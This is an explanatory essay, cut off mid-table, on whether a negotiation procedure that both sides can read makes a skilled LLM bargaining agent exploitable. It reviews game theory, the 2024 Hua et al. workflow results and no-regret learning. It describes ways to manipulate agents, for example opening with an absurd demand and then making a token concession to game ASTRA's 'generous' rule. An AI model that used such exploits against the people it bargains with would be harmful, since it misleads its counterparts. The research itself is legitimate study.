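# Can a Shared Negotiation Tool Make a Skilled AI Agent Easier to Exploit?

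## Bargaining games, exploitability and negotiation tools

An AI negotiation agent is a program that bargains on behalf of a person or a company. Many such agents now run on a large language model, so they make offers, give reasons, refuse and accept in ordinary sentences. Some firms already use automated bargaining. In 2022, Walmart adopted a platform from the company Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts that human staff could not have handled one by one (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, *Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025). For *Project Deal*, the AI company Anthropic set up a week-long classified market for employees of its San Francisco office, with AI agents on both sides of the trades. It wanted to know, among other things, whether stronger models would have an advantage.

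Researchers who study such contests borrow their vocabulary from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide.

### Payoffs and equilibrium

A game, in this sense, consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a number (the payoff) for each player at every combination of actions. With two players, all of this fits into a payoff matrix. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Police hold two suspects in separate rooms, and each suspect can cooperate with the other by staying silent or defect by informing. Hua, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Game-theoretic LLM*, use the following payoffs, with the row player's number first:

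| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the strategy that earns a player the most against a given strategy of the other player. If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 from cooperating and 5 from defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Defecting is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the other player does. The column player has the same payoffs, so defecting is dominant for that player too.

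A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The only one here is mutual defection, which gives each player 1 when both could have had 3. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse, so mutual defection is not Pareto optimal. An equilibrium therefore need not be a good result for anyone.

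Most games have no dominant strategy. A strategy can be a single action, a random mix of actions, or a full plan for what to say and accept at every turn of a conversation.

### Dividing books, hats and balls

In bargaining, the players usually cannot see each other's payoffs, and either can walk away. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) introduced a common test task with both features. Two players see the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls and have to agree who gets what. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 for the whole pool. Every item is worth something to at least one player, and some are worth something to both, so they cannot both score 10. After ten turns they may give up, and then both get 0.

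That zero is their outside option, which is what each party gets if there is no deal. The negotiation literature calls it the BATNA, or "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". Outside the laboratory, it is rarely zero for both sides. For example, a tenant with a second flat on offer can refuse terms that a tenant without one has to accept.

*Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (2019) includes a dialogue in which two players, here called A and B, divide four books, one hat and one ball. A values each book at 0, the hat at 7 and the ball at 3. B values each book at 1, the hat at 6 and the ball at 0. Both insist on the hat until B gives way. A takes the hat and the ball, for 10 points, and B takes the four books, for 4.

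This division is Pareto optimal because A has everything it values and B could gain only by taking the hat from A. If A had taken only the hat and left the ball to B, the score would have been 7 to 4, wasting 3 points because the ball is worth nothing to B.

The division is not envy-free, though. In an envy-free division, neither side prefers the other's share to its own, but here B values its own share at 4 and A's at 6. No division of this pool is envy-free, because both players value the hat more than everything else combined. If B had instead valued the hat at 2 and each book at 2, the same division would give B 8 points, B would value A's share at only 2, and neither player would envy the other. Whether a division is envy-free can therefore depend on values that only B knows, and A has to guess them from what B says and refuses.

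### Exploitability in zero-sum games

The word "exploitable" has its exact meaning in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Every finite game of this kind has a value, v: the average payoff that the first player can guarantee, and that the second player can hold the first player down to. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines the exploitability of a strategy as the gap between that value and the strategy's worst-case payoff. For a strategy x of the first player:

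exploitability of x = v − min u(x, y)

Here u(x, y) is what x earns on average against strategy y, and the minimum is over every y the opponent could choose. Since the opponent's gain is the player's loss, the worst case for x is also the opponent's best response to x.

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, the value of the game is 0. "Always rock" earns −1 against paper, so its exploitability is 1, the highest possible. A player who chooses rock half the time and splits the rest evenly loses an average of a quarter of a point per round to an opponent who always plays paper. A player who chooses each move a third of the time earns 0 on average against any opponent, and so has an exploitability of 0.

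An opponent who knows that a player uses the uniform mix still cannot exploit it, as long as each individual draw stays secret, so predictability alone does not explain why "always rock" is exploitable. The same is true of the equilibrium mix in any zero-sum game. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) explains that in these games, the best strategy for a player who must announce it in advance is the same as the ordinary equilibrium strategy, so announcing it does no harm. *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* (Damer and Gini, 2017) describes a player who draws moves from the digits of π. An opponent could in theory forecast every move, but the flaw is harmless because nobody can check all the sequences of that type in practice.

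How much a player risks by revealing a strategy depends on what an opponent can do with the knowledge. Even a deterministic strategy can be safe to announce. For example, a player who always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma is completely predictable but never gets a payoff below 1.

The essay *rock paper scissors is not solved in practice* points out that choosing each move at random with equal probability only breaks even, whether the opponent is one of the best players or somebody who always plays rock. To profit from weak opponents, a player has to depart from this safe strategy, and a cleverer opponent can exploit each departure.

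Exploitability is also a poor measure of skill. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) note that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable. Match results can understate exploitability, because a good opponent that isn't looking for a weakness may never find it. In their test on Leduc poker, a miniature form of the game, a trained agent lost by 0.72 per game to an opponent that played close to equilibrium. Against a perfect best response, it would have lost about 2.4 per game, averaged over the two seats.

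### Why the word is looser in bargaining

In a zero-sum game, an opponent who does the best for itself also does the worst for you. This isn't necessarily true in bargaining, because both sides can gain from a deal. An opponent who wants points normally wants an agreement, while one who wants to hurt you can refuse every offer. Saying that a bargainer "got exploited" can refer to at least three different complaints.

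Exploitability can mean a low worst-case payoff. The natural benchmark is Damer and Gini's "safety value", the most that a player can guarantee regardless of what the other player does. In the game of books, hats and balls this is 0, because the other side can always refuse to agree. The worst case is therefore 0 for every strategy, and all of them count as perfectly unexploitable under the zero-sum formula (with the safety value in place of v). Damer and Gini run into the same problem in games where the opponent has a move that hurts the player whatever the player does. The worst case is informative when an agent can agree to something worse than its outside option, such as a sale below cost.

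Another complaint is a low payoff against a best-responding opponent, one who knows the agent's strategy and maximises its own score. Return to the pool with one hat. Suppose A accepts any deal worth at least 3 points, and B knows it. B keeps the hat and the books, for 10 points, and leaves A the ball, for 3. Now suppose instead that A refuses everything short of the hat and the ball, and B knows that. B's best response is to take the books for 4 points, and A gets 10. A is equally predictable in both cases. The knowledge costs A dearly in one and makes it rich in the other, which is why, as Damer and Gini note, a player can benefit from committing itself openly. (If B has also sworn to have the hat, they both get nothing.)

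Payoff against a best response is probably the closest thing in bargaining to exploitability in the strict sense. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) reports exploitability for zero-sum games and payoff against a best response for the rest. The split of 10 to 4 is an equilibrium if A holds firm, and 3 to 10 is an equilibrium if B does, so the game has no single value from which to subtract that payoff. Anyone who calls a bargainer exploitable therefore has to specify a baseline for comparison.

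The weakest complaint is that an agent earned less than the other side. B scored 4 to A's 10, but B did as well as it could against an opponent who would not give up the hat. Each score is also on a private scale, so a point may not be worth the same to both. Totals can also hide differences in how agents bargain. In the bargaining game of *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), agents that reasoned by explicit probability calculations pushed hard and often rejected offers, while language models accepted most offers, yet overall results could look similar. An agent that accepts most offers may do fine until it meets an opponent who has noticed this and exploits it.

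Even formal definitions of exploitability change meaning outside zero-sum games. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) measures exploitability as the average amount that the players could each gain by switching to a best response. By this measure, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma has an exploitability of 2, since either player could raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. The player who kept cooperating would drop from 3 to 0, a loss of 3 that the formula doesn't measure.

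Research on language models tends to group several of these comparisons together. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* compares the models' results with equilibrium predictions, rational opponents and adversarial opponents. It finds that the models concede too much and are vulnerable to anchoring, in which an extreme opening offer pulls later offers towards it. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) gives some reason to expect this, observing that agents trained in settings where everyone can gain may have learned to cooperate in a way that others can exploit.

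### Tools that both sides can read

A shared tool here means a negotiation procedure open to all parties. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surveys a wider family of "auxiliary modules" that help language models play games. For bargaining, such help comes in roughly three forms, without sharp borders between them.

A workflow is a fixed series of steps that the model follows. In the main example, by Hua and colleagues, the agent estimates what the other side values, proposes a division, and revises its estimate after a refusal.

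A prompt template is text that the agent reads before it bargains, and it can change the results. Vaccaro and colleagues had 253 people write prompts for negotiation agents, then ran about 120,000 negotiations between the agents, which all ran on GPT-4o-mini. Agents whose prompts stressed warmth reached more deals but claimed less of the value in them.

With an external decision engine, ordinary software works out the offers and the model does the talking. Kwon, Hae and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRA*, built an agent that first classifies the partner's latest move as greedy, neutral or generous. It then sets a weight λ between 0 and 1 and asks a solver for offers that maximise

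own score + (1 − λ) × partner's score

subject to a cap on its own score. Finally it picks among the candidates by tactical fit and the estimated chance that the partner will accept. Against greedy partners the agent set λ at around 0.9, and against generous ones at around 0.3, where the partner's score counts for much more. The rule for "generous" is that the partner asks for less than it did in its previous offer. A counterpart who had read this could open with an absurd demand, make a small concession for show, and hope for kinder treatment.

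A negotiation tool is "shared" if the other side can read its procedure, whether they use it too or study it and keep bargaining in their own way. Such procedures have become easy to distribute. *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (Anthropic, 2025) introduced folders of instructions and scripts that an agent finds and loads when a task needs them, and Anthropic published the format as an open standard in December 2025.

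Hua and colleagues reported an experiment in which two weaker models gained from using a negotiation workflow, while the strongest appeared to do better without it. Does a skilled agent become easier to exploit when it adopts a procedure that its counterpart can read? If so, is the cause the agent's skill or the procedure's rules?

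## The experiment that raised the question

Hua and colleagues published their paper in November 2024. Much of it deals with textbook games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players can see all the payoffs. The negotiation workflow comes from the part about games where each side's values are private. Newer models have long since replaced the ones they tested, so the scores are a poor guide to what a current agent can do. But the argument over whether a skilled agent should adopt a shared tool started with these scores, and it depends on the workflow's details.

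### How the workflow picks an offer

Two agents, called Alice and Bob in the paper, have to divide a pool of items. Suppose Alice uses the workflow. Alice knows its own values but not Bob's, so it starts from a list of all the values Bob could have and treats them as equally likely. It then repeats three steps until there is a deal.

Alice first chooses the division it values most among those that have some chance of being envy-free.

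maximise U(L), subject to P_EF(L) > 0

Here L is a division of the items, U(L) is the value of Alice's share to Alice, and P_EF(L) is the probability, given Alice's current beliefs about Bob, that neither side would prefer the other's share. Alice can offer any division for which this probability is above zero. The opening offer therefore tends to be greedy, because Alice can offer Bob a tiny share if even one version of Bob on the list of possibilities would be content with it.

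The second step is to make the offer. If Bob accepts, the negotiation is over.

If Bob refuses, Alice revises its beliefs with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence:

P(v | refusal) = P(refusal | v) × P(v) / Σ P(refusal | w) × P(w)

In this formula v is one candidate for Bob's values, and the sum runs over all the candidates w. Alice also needs to know how likely each candidate would be to refuse, and for this the workflow recognises only two reasons:

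- Bob would rather have Alice's share than its own. The likelihood of a refusal is then 1/(1 + γ).
- Bob doesn't envy Alice, but some other division would give Bob more and also has a chance of being envy-free. The likelihood is then γ/(1 + γ).

A candidate with neither reason gets a likelihood of 0. The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and stands for Bob's readiness to turn down a fair offer in the hope of a better one. Hua and colleagues had no way of knowing γ, so they set it to 1, which makes both likelihoods 1/2. (It may look odd that an envious Bob refuses only half the time. This does no harm, because Bayes' rule depends only on the ratio between the likelihoods.)

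With γ at 1, the update only eliminates candidates. Those with no reason to refuse drop out, and those with any reason stay on the list with the same odds relative to each other. A smaller positive γ would change the odds but not the next offer, because the choosing step depends only on which candidates have a probability above zero, and those would be the same.

### One round by hand

Take a pool of one book, one hat and one ball. Alice values the book at 5, the hat at 4 and the ball at 1. There are 66 ways for Bob to spread 10 points over three items in whole numbers, but three are enough to show the method:

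| Candidate for Bob | Book | Hat | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball lover | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Hat lover | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Book lover | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Each starts with a probability of 1/3. In reality, Bob is the hat lover.

Alice would prefer to keep everything, but no candidate would be content with nothing. Her next best division gives her the book and the hat, worth 9, and gives Bob the ball. A ball lover would be happy with this, so the division has a 1/3 chance of being envy-free, and Alice offers it.

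Bob refuses, since the ball is worth 2 to a hat lover and the other two items are worth 8. Now Alice goes through the list. A hat lover and a book lover would both have envied Alice's share, so each gets a likelihood of 1/2. A ball lover would already have had 10 points, the most possible, and would have had no reason to refuse, so its likelihood is 0. The new probability of the hat lover is

(1/2 × 1/3) / (0 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 1/2

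and the book lover also gets 1/2. With the ball lover gone, nobody on the list would be content with only the ball. Alice's best remaining option is to keep the book and the ball, for 6 points, and offer Bob the hat. A hat lover gets 6 points from this and values Alice's share at 4. If Bob accepts, both score 6.

But Bob could also hold out for the hat and the ball, which are worth 8 to a hat lover. That would leave Alice with the book, worth exactly half of Alice's total, so this division is envy-free too. So if Bob refuses the hat alone, the hat lover has a reason of the second kind and the book lover has one of the first kind. Both likelihoods are 1/2, so the probabilities don't change and the rule produces the same offer again. If Alice follows the procedure exactly, Alice can't learn from this refusal and has no reason to give in to it.

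Errors are harder to undo. Suppose Bob had really been the ball lover and had refused the first offer out of stubbornness. Alice would have ruled out his true values, and no later Bayesian update could restore them, because any likelihood multiplied by a prior of zero is still zero. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that the update relies on the opponent being rational as they define it, and that deception could defeat it.

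### What the agents did with it

The paper includes one complete negotiation between two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus model, called Alice and Bob, both using the workflow. The pool had two books, three hats and two balls. Alice said that the balls were worthless to it and that it valued books and hats equally. Bob said that books mattered little and that balls were worth something, though less than hats. If both told the truth and values are whole numbers, Alice must have valued each book and hat at 2, and Bob must have valued each book at 1, each hat at 2 and each ball at 1.

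Alice opened by asking for both books and two hats, worth 8 points. Bob countered, and Alice came down to both books and one hat, which would give each side 6. Bob then asked for all the hats and balls, which would give Bob 8 and Alice 4. Alice repeated its previous offer, calling it final, and Bob accepted. Their combined score of 12 is the highest possible for this pool.

The rule predicts a repeated offer when a refusal carries no new information, but it doesn't predict the opening offer. Under the rule, Alice should have started by asking for all the books and hats, because the list of possible Bobs includes some who care mainly about balls. So Opus seems to have followed the general idea of the procedure and used some judgement of its own. The two agents were also very open about which items they wanted, which helps when the other side is trying to find a fair division but is risky when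 it isn't.

### The test

The negotiations used the *Deal or No Deal?* game of books, hats and balls. Lewis and colleagues had set aside 526 human dialogues for testing. Hua and colleagues ranked these by difficulty and, to save money, used only the 50 hardest. They measured difficulty by adding up the differences between the two players' values for a book, a hat and a ball. A smaller sum means a harder negotiation, because the players want more of the same things.

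Results from human negotiators support this measure. In the 13 cases where the values differed by only 2, people reached a deal 54% of the time, and 31% of the negotiations ended in an envy-free division. Across the 217 cases in the widest group, with differences of up to 11, the figures were 74% and 68%.

The scores cover the 44 of the 50 cases that have an envy-free division. The paper sometimes refers to averages over 50 cases, but the models' agreement rates are all multiples of 1/44. Players in these cases can gain something from cooperation, but not much. The best envy-free divisions average 12.48 points for the two players combined. If both players had identical values, every complete division would total 10 points, and one side's gain would be the other's loss. The selection also suits the workflow, which only proposes divisions that might be envy-free. In a case with no envy-free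 division, an agent that learned enough about its opponent would run out of permitted offers.

The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, and on OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. All the tests were self-play, in which a model bargains with a copy of itself. The code that Hua and colleagues released has a single setting for the model and a separate switch that gives the workflow to neither agent, to Alice, to Bob or to both. Because Sonnet never bargained with Opus, for example, "stronger" and "weaker" describe how well a model did against its own copy.

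o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, took part only without the workflow. One reason was cost. The other was that it had not performed well with external workflows in preliminary experiments. This is an unfortunate gap, since o1 was the second-best unaided negotiator, and a second skilled model would have shown whether Sonnet's results were peculiar to Sonnet.

### Neither side, then both sides

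The scores below are averages per negotiation. The top row is the envy-free and Pareto-optimal division with the highest total.

| Workflow used by | Bargainers | Agreement | Alice | Bob | Total | Pareto optimal | Envy-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Best possible | 100% | 5.82 | 6.66 | 12.48 | 100% | 100% |
| Neither | Humans | 68% | 3.32 | 3.39 | 6.64 | 43% | 45% |
| Neither | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 5.55 | 5.57 | 11.11 | 70% | 70% |
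| Neither | o1 | 75% | 4.39 | 4.43 | 8.82 | 45% | 48% |
| Neither | GPT-4o | 64% | 2.80 | 4.38 | 7.14 | 41% | 39% |
| Neither | Claude 3 Opus | 48% | 2.68 | 3.02 | 5.70 | 36% | 27% |
| Both | Claude 3 Opus | 100% | 5.82 | 6.50 | 12.31 | 91% | 93% |
| Both | GPT-4o | 100% | 5.93 | 6.25 | 12.18 | 86% | 100% |
| Both | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 5.93 | 6.16 | 12.11 | 80% | 98% |

When both sides used the workflow, every negotiation ended in a deal, and the totals came within 0.4 points of the best possible. Negotiations also got shorter. GPT-4o averaged 18 rounds without the workflow and 5 with it.

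Opus was the worst negotiator without the workflow and the best with it, while Sonnet went from best to worst. Sonnet beat Opus by 5.41 points without the workflow, but Opus beat Sonnet by only 0.20 points with it. The second gap comes from 44 negotiations per model, and Hua and colleagues give no margin of error for it. It is therefore safer to say that the workflow erased the difference between the models than that it made Opus better than Sonnet.

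The unaided ranking also mainly reflects how often each model reached agreement. A failed negotiation scores 0, so dividing each total by the agreement rate gives the average total for completed deals, which is about 11.9 for Opus, 11.8 for o1, 11.6 for Sonnet and 11.2 for GPT-4o. Opus's deals were as good as Sonnet's on average, though Opus may have closed mainly the easier cases, which would raise its average. But it reached agreement in only 21 of the 44 cases, against 30 for the human players, so the paper's remark that all the models beat the human baseline doesn't hold for Opus.

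Reaching more deals explains most of Opus's gain from the workflow. If Opus had reached a deal every time, at its usual quality, its total would have risen from 5.70 to about 11.9. That increase is over nine-tenths of the actual gain. Sonnet had failed to reach a deal in only two cases and was already within 1.4 points of the maximum, so any tool that reliably produced agreements would have helped Opus much more than Sonnet.

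Hua and colleagues describe universal agreement as the agents reaching a Nash equilibrium. This is a lenient standard because lopsided deals can also be equilibria, and we can't tell from the agreement rate which agent got the better deal.

To interpret small differences in individual scores, it helps to compare GPT-4o's results at two settings of its temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. When both agents used the workflow, it kept their total score much more stable than the split between them. The total was 12.20 at the low setting and 12.18 at the high one, while Alice's average rose from 5.53 to 5.93 and Bob's fell by about as much.

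### When only one side uses it

In the remaining two conditions, only one agent used the workflow, and the other bargained with its ordinary prompt. Alice used the workflow in one condition and Bob used it in the other. Both agents still ran on the same model, so neither had an advantage in basic ability.

In these mixed pairs, the non-user usually scored more than the user, even though the user had a method for working out what its opponent wanted and finding the best offer consistent with that.

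Hua and colleagues attribute this finding to skill, with the strongest model better off refusing the workflow. Another possible explanation is the envy-free rule. But a user that scores less than its opponent has been exploited only in the weakest sense. It might still have scored more than it would have without the workflow, and this is a real possibility for Opus, which failed to reach a deal more than half the time when unaided. To tell whether adopting the workflow was a mistake, we need to compare the user's score with what the same agent, in the same seat, would have earned as a non-user.

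The seat matters because the 44 cases aren't symmetrical. In the best possible divisions, Bob averages 0.84 points more than Alice, so a Bob that outscores Alice by half a point may not have negotiated better.

### Tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the mixed-pair test with models from 2025 or 2026. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest published work. It had 13 models negotiate scenarios from business school courses, with and without a "harness" that tracks what the other side seems to want and plans goals and tactics for each round. The harness has a similar purpose to the workflow, but uses general planning rather than a formula for choosing offers.

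In one scenario, a job offer with several terms to settle, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The score was the share of the possible joint gain that the two sides created. Six models improved significantly with the harness. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 0.80 to 0.90, and Grok-3's from 0.85 to 0.96. The scores of the three models that had done best without it, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, changed by 0.01 or less.

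These results match the first half of the 2024 pattern, in which structured help does most for agents that were doing badly, but they don't show the reversal. GPT-5 had the highest average with and without the harness, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the worst without it, was still level with the lowest scorers when every model had it. The strongest models also handled the extra instructions without the trouble o1 reportedly had. In the scenarios with several terms, GPT-5.2's arithmetic stayed 100% accurate, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 80% to 57%.

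Zhu and colleagues analysed the two modes separately when different models played each other, so these games can't show what happens when an agent with the harness meets one without it. In their closest equivalent, GPT-5 bought a property from business students, who had no harness, and only the price was negotiable. GPT-5 captured about 60% of the available gain on average. Its share was somewhat higher with the harness than without, though the difference was not statistically significant. The harness therefore did GPT-5 no visible harm in this test, but the students were not copies of GPT-5, and the harness didn't restrict it to offers that might be envy-free.

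Hua and colleagues attribute the workflow's success when both sides had it to the agents' accuracy in estimating each other's values. Estimating values from dialogue is feasible. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) describes a system that updates its beliefs about an opponent's priorities, and it beat uniform guessing on *Deal or No Deal?* dialogues without training on that game. But good estimates may not be enough for the workflow to succeed.

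In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two newer models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, bargain over the sale of a car with ten terms to settle. In some runs, one or both sides received a ranked summary of the other's preferences. The agents understood the information and mentioned it early in their reasoning, but made poor use of it. The final deals followed the first price named much more closely than they followed the agents' priorities.

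The researchers then required both agents to fill in a template before each offer, stating what they would give up and what they wanted in return. Individual turns looked more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient. Unlike the 2024 workflow, the template left the choice of offer entirely to the model. This suggests that much of the workflow's success came from its rule for choosing offers, not only from its estimates of the other side's values.

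Surprisingly, when only the seller knew the other side's preferences, the seller ended up with less than when neither side knew the other's, and the buyer ended up with more. Cosentino and colleagues found that the informed seller often used its knowledge to accommodate the buyer without getting enough in return.

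## First view: a skilled bargainer gives up more than it gains

Hua and colleagues treat the choice of whether to use the workflow as a game in its own right, played before the bargaining starts. Each side decides whether to adopt the tool, the two negotiate, and each side's payoff is whatever it gets from the negotiation. If both sides run on the same model, and we ignore the difference between Alice's seat and Bob's, four numbers describe this adoption game:

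| | Other side uses the tool | Other side doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Use the tool** | R | S |
| **Don't use it** | T | P |

R is what a user earns against another user, and P is what a non-user earns against another non-user. In a mixed pair, the user gets S and the non-user gets T. (The letters come from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they stand for reward, sucker's payoff, temptation and punishment.)

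An agent often has to choose before it knows what the other side will do. If the other side adopts with probability q, adopting pays on average when

qR + (1 − q)S > qT + (1 − q)P

which is the same as

q(R − T) + (1 − q)(S − P) > 0

The tool adds R − T to an agent's payoff when the other side uses it, and S − P when the other side doesn't. Adopting is dominant if both are positive, and refusing is dominant if both are negative. When the signs differ, the better choice depends on q. For example, if the tool helps against users but hurts against non-users, adopting is better only when q is greater than (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)). Such a tool could fail to spread even if everyone would want it once it was common.

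### How skill could reverse the answer

Here are some invented payoffs for a weak negotiator and a strong one, each facing a copy of itself:

| | R | T | S | P | R − T | S − P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak** | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 | +1 | +2 |
| **Strong** | 6 | 7 | 4.5 | 5.5 | −1 | −1 |

The weak negotiator should always adopt the tool and the strong one should always refuse it, although both end up with 6 points when everyone uses it.

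Part of the difference is that a strong negotiator has a high P. It already closes most of its deals, so it has a good income to lose if it adopts the tool when the other side doesn't. But a high P alone can't make refusal dominant, because P doesn't appear in R − T. The strong negotiator must also earn more than R by refusing the tool when the other side adopts it.

Two users already come close to the highest possible total, so a non-user can get much more than R only by taking nearly all of the extra from the user's share. The argument therefore holds only if the non-user is capable enough to do this, which raises T and lowers S together.

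The strong negotiator's payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma (T > R > P > S). Two strong negotiators both refuse the tool and get 5.5 each, although they would get 6 each if both used it. If refusal is dominant for a skilled agent, each agent is right to refuse, even though this leaves both worse off.

The table assumes that both agents are equally skilled, because in self-play they are the same model. An agent's T depends on its own skill as a non-user, but its S depends mainly on its opponent's skill, because the opponent is the one who exploits it. A strong agent that adopted the tool and then met a weak non-user might keep much more than 4.5. So the case against adoption is strongest where skilled agents mostly deal with each other.

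### The explanation from skill

Hua and colleagues concluded that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's dominant strategy is not to use the workflow. For GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, they found that both sides use it in equilibrium. They suggested that Sonnet's "advanced negotiation capabilities" may explain the difference. Whether refusal is dominant for Sonnet depends on small gaps between payoffs, which are checked in a later section.

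The explanation fits some of the scores well. Averaged over the two seats, P was about 5.6 points for Sonnet, 3.6 for GPT-4o and 2.9 for Opus, while R was between 6.0 and 6.2 for all three. Sonnet therefore stood to gain only about half a point if everyone adopted the tool, compared with more than three points for Opus. T was also highest for Sonnet, which is what we would expect if skilled non-users profit most from facing a user.

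S fits this view less well. If skilled non-users take the most from users, S should have been lowest for Sonnet, but it was lowest for GPT-4o. Something other than skill at taking points from a user must have affected the mixed pairs, at least for GPT-4o. The high P is better supported, and it requires only that Sonnet was already doing well, not that any agent exploited another.

### What a seller can do with a known rule

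The argument so far doesn't assume that the other side knows how the tool works. But opponents can inspect a shared tool, and an opponent who can predict an agent's next move might take more from that agent. Economists and computer scientists have worked out exactly how much more for one family of procedures, called no-regret learning algorithms.

A no-regret algorithm chooses from a fixed set of actions in each round. It guarantees that no single action, used in every round, would have earned noticeably more per round. Many common versions are also "mean-based", meaning they nearly always pick the action that would have earned the most so far. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) cites evidence that advertisers' bidding on the search engine Bing is largely consistent with no-regret learning.

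They consider a seller who offers one item per round to the same buyer. In their example, the item's value to the buyer varies at random. It is worth 1/4 in half of the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the remaining quarter, for an average of 1/2. A seller who posts the same price every round can earn at most 1/4 per round on average, or 300 over 1,200 rounds. Prices of 1/4, 1/2 and 1 all achieve this.

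Now suppose the seller knows that the buyer is mean-based. The buyer can either stay out or bid, and if it bids it gets the item at a price the seller has set for that round. The seller gives the item away for the first 600 rounds and charges 1 for the next 600. The buyer keeps a separate record of how bidding has gone for each of its three possible values:

- When the item is worth 1, bidding never loses money, so the buyer bids to the end.
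- When it is worth 1/2, the buyer gains 1/2 each time in the free half and loses 1/2 each time afterwards. Its record only falls back to zero in the last round, so it also bids to the end.
- When it is worth 1/4, the buyer gains 1/4 each time and then loses 3/4 each time. Its record reaches zero around round 800, and after that it stays out.

The seller earns nothing in the first half. From round 601 to round 800, it sells every time and earns 200. In the last 400 rounds, it sells about half the time and earns another 200. Its total of 400 is a third more than it could have earned with any fixed price.

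The buyer overpays because its record from the free rounds still makes bidding look worthwhile. Braverman and colleagues prove that, with a more elaborate menu of bids, the seller can get arbitrarily close to the buyer's entire value for the item, which would be 600 here. The seller needs to know how the buyer learns, but it can fix the scheme before the first round without knowing the buyer's values. This suggests that publishing a negotiation procedure can hurt the user even if the user's values stay private.

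Banning bids above the item's value helps, but the seller can still earn 350 in the example by setting a minimum bid that falls over time.

A better algorithm stops the scheme. Braverman and colleagues construct one in which the buyer also compares its results with what it would have earned by acting as it does when the item is worth less to it. In the example, a buyer with a value of 1/2 would find that it earns more by quitting at round 800, as it does when its value is 1/4. Against this algorithm, the seller can't earn noticeably more than it would by charging the best fixed price, even though it knows this algorithm too.

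### From sales to games in general

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, extend this to any two-player game. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg payoff, which is the most a player can get by announcing a strategy in advance and letting the other side best respond. It is never lower than the player's payoff in a Nash equilibrium and is often higher. They prove that, under mild conditions, a player who repeatedly faces a no-regret learner can get almost the Stackelberg payoff per round. The player only has to stick to roughly the strategy it would have announced, because the learner will eventually settle on the best response.

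Against a mean-based learner, a player can sometimes do even better. Deng and colleagues give an example in which the row player exploits a learner that chooses columns. The row player's payoff comes first, and ε is a very small positive number:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The row player has a Stackelberg payoff of 0. It would like to play Bottom against Right, but if it announces Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Middle.

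Instead, the row player plays Top for the first half of the game, and the learner settles on Left, the only column that earns anything against Top. The row player then switches to Bottom for the second half. Left now loses 1 per round, which soon wipes out its tiny accumulated gains. Middle is now the best reply, but it would have lost 1 in every round of the first half, and its total only recovers at the end of the game. The learner therefore plays Right, and the row player gets 2 per round for almost the entire second half, or about 1 per round overall.

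As with the free items, the exploiter uses the early rounds to build up a misleading record. Finding the best such plan can be difficult, and *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) and *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) both study how difficult it is. This difficulty gives the learner limited protection, because each of the plans above has only two phases and still beats the benchmark.

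Deng and colleagues also show two cases in which an opponent can't get noticeably more than the Stackelberg payoff from a no-regret learner. The first is a zero-sum game, where the Stackelberg payoff is the ordinary value of the game. The second is any game in which the learner meets a stricter condition called no swap regret, which means that for each action it uses, no substitute would have done noticeably better in the rounds where it used that action. Bargaining isn't zero-sum, so a negotiation tool would have to meet the stricter condition to have this guarantee.

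### Lying to your own agent

In these examples, one side learns and the other exploits it. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, give reasons to doubt that a shared tool would prevent this, even if both sides then have the same procedure. They study people who each hand their decisions to a no-regret agent, and ask whether these people should tell their agents the truth.

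In one case, two firms make the same product at a cost of 1/2 per unit. The market price is 1 minus the total quantity they produce. Each firm's agent chooses how much to make and relies on its owner to tell it the cost.

| Cost that the firms report | Quantities | Price | True profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report 1/2 (the truth) | 1/6 and 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 and 1/36 |
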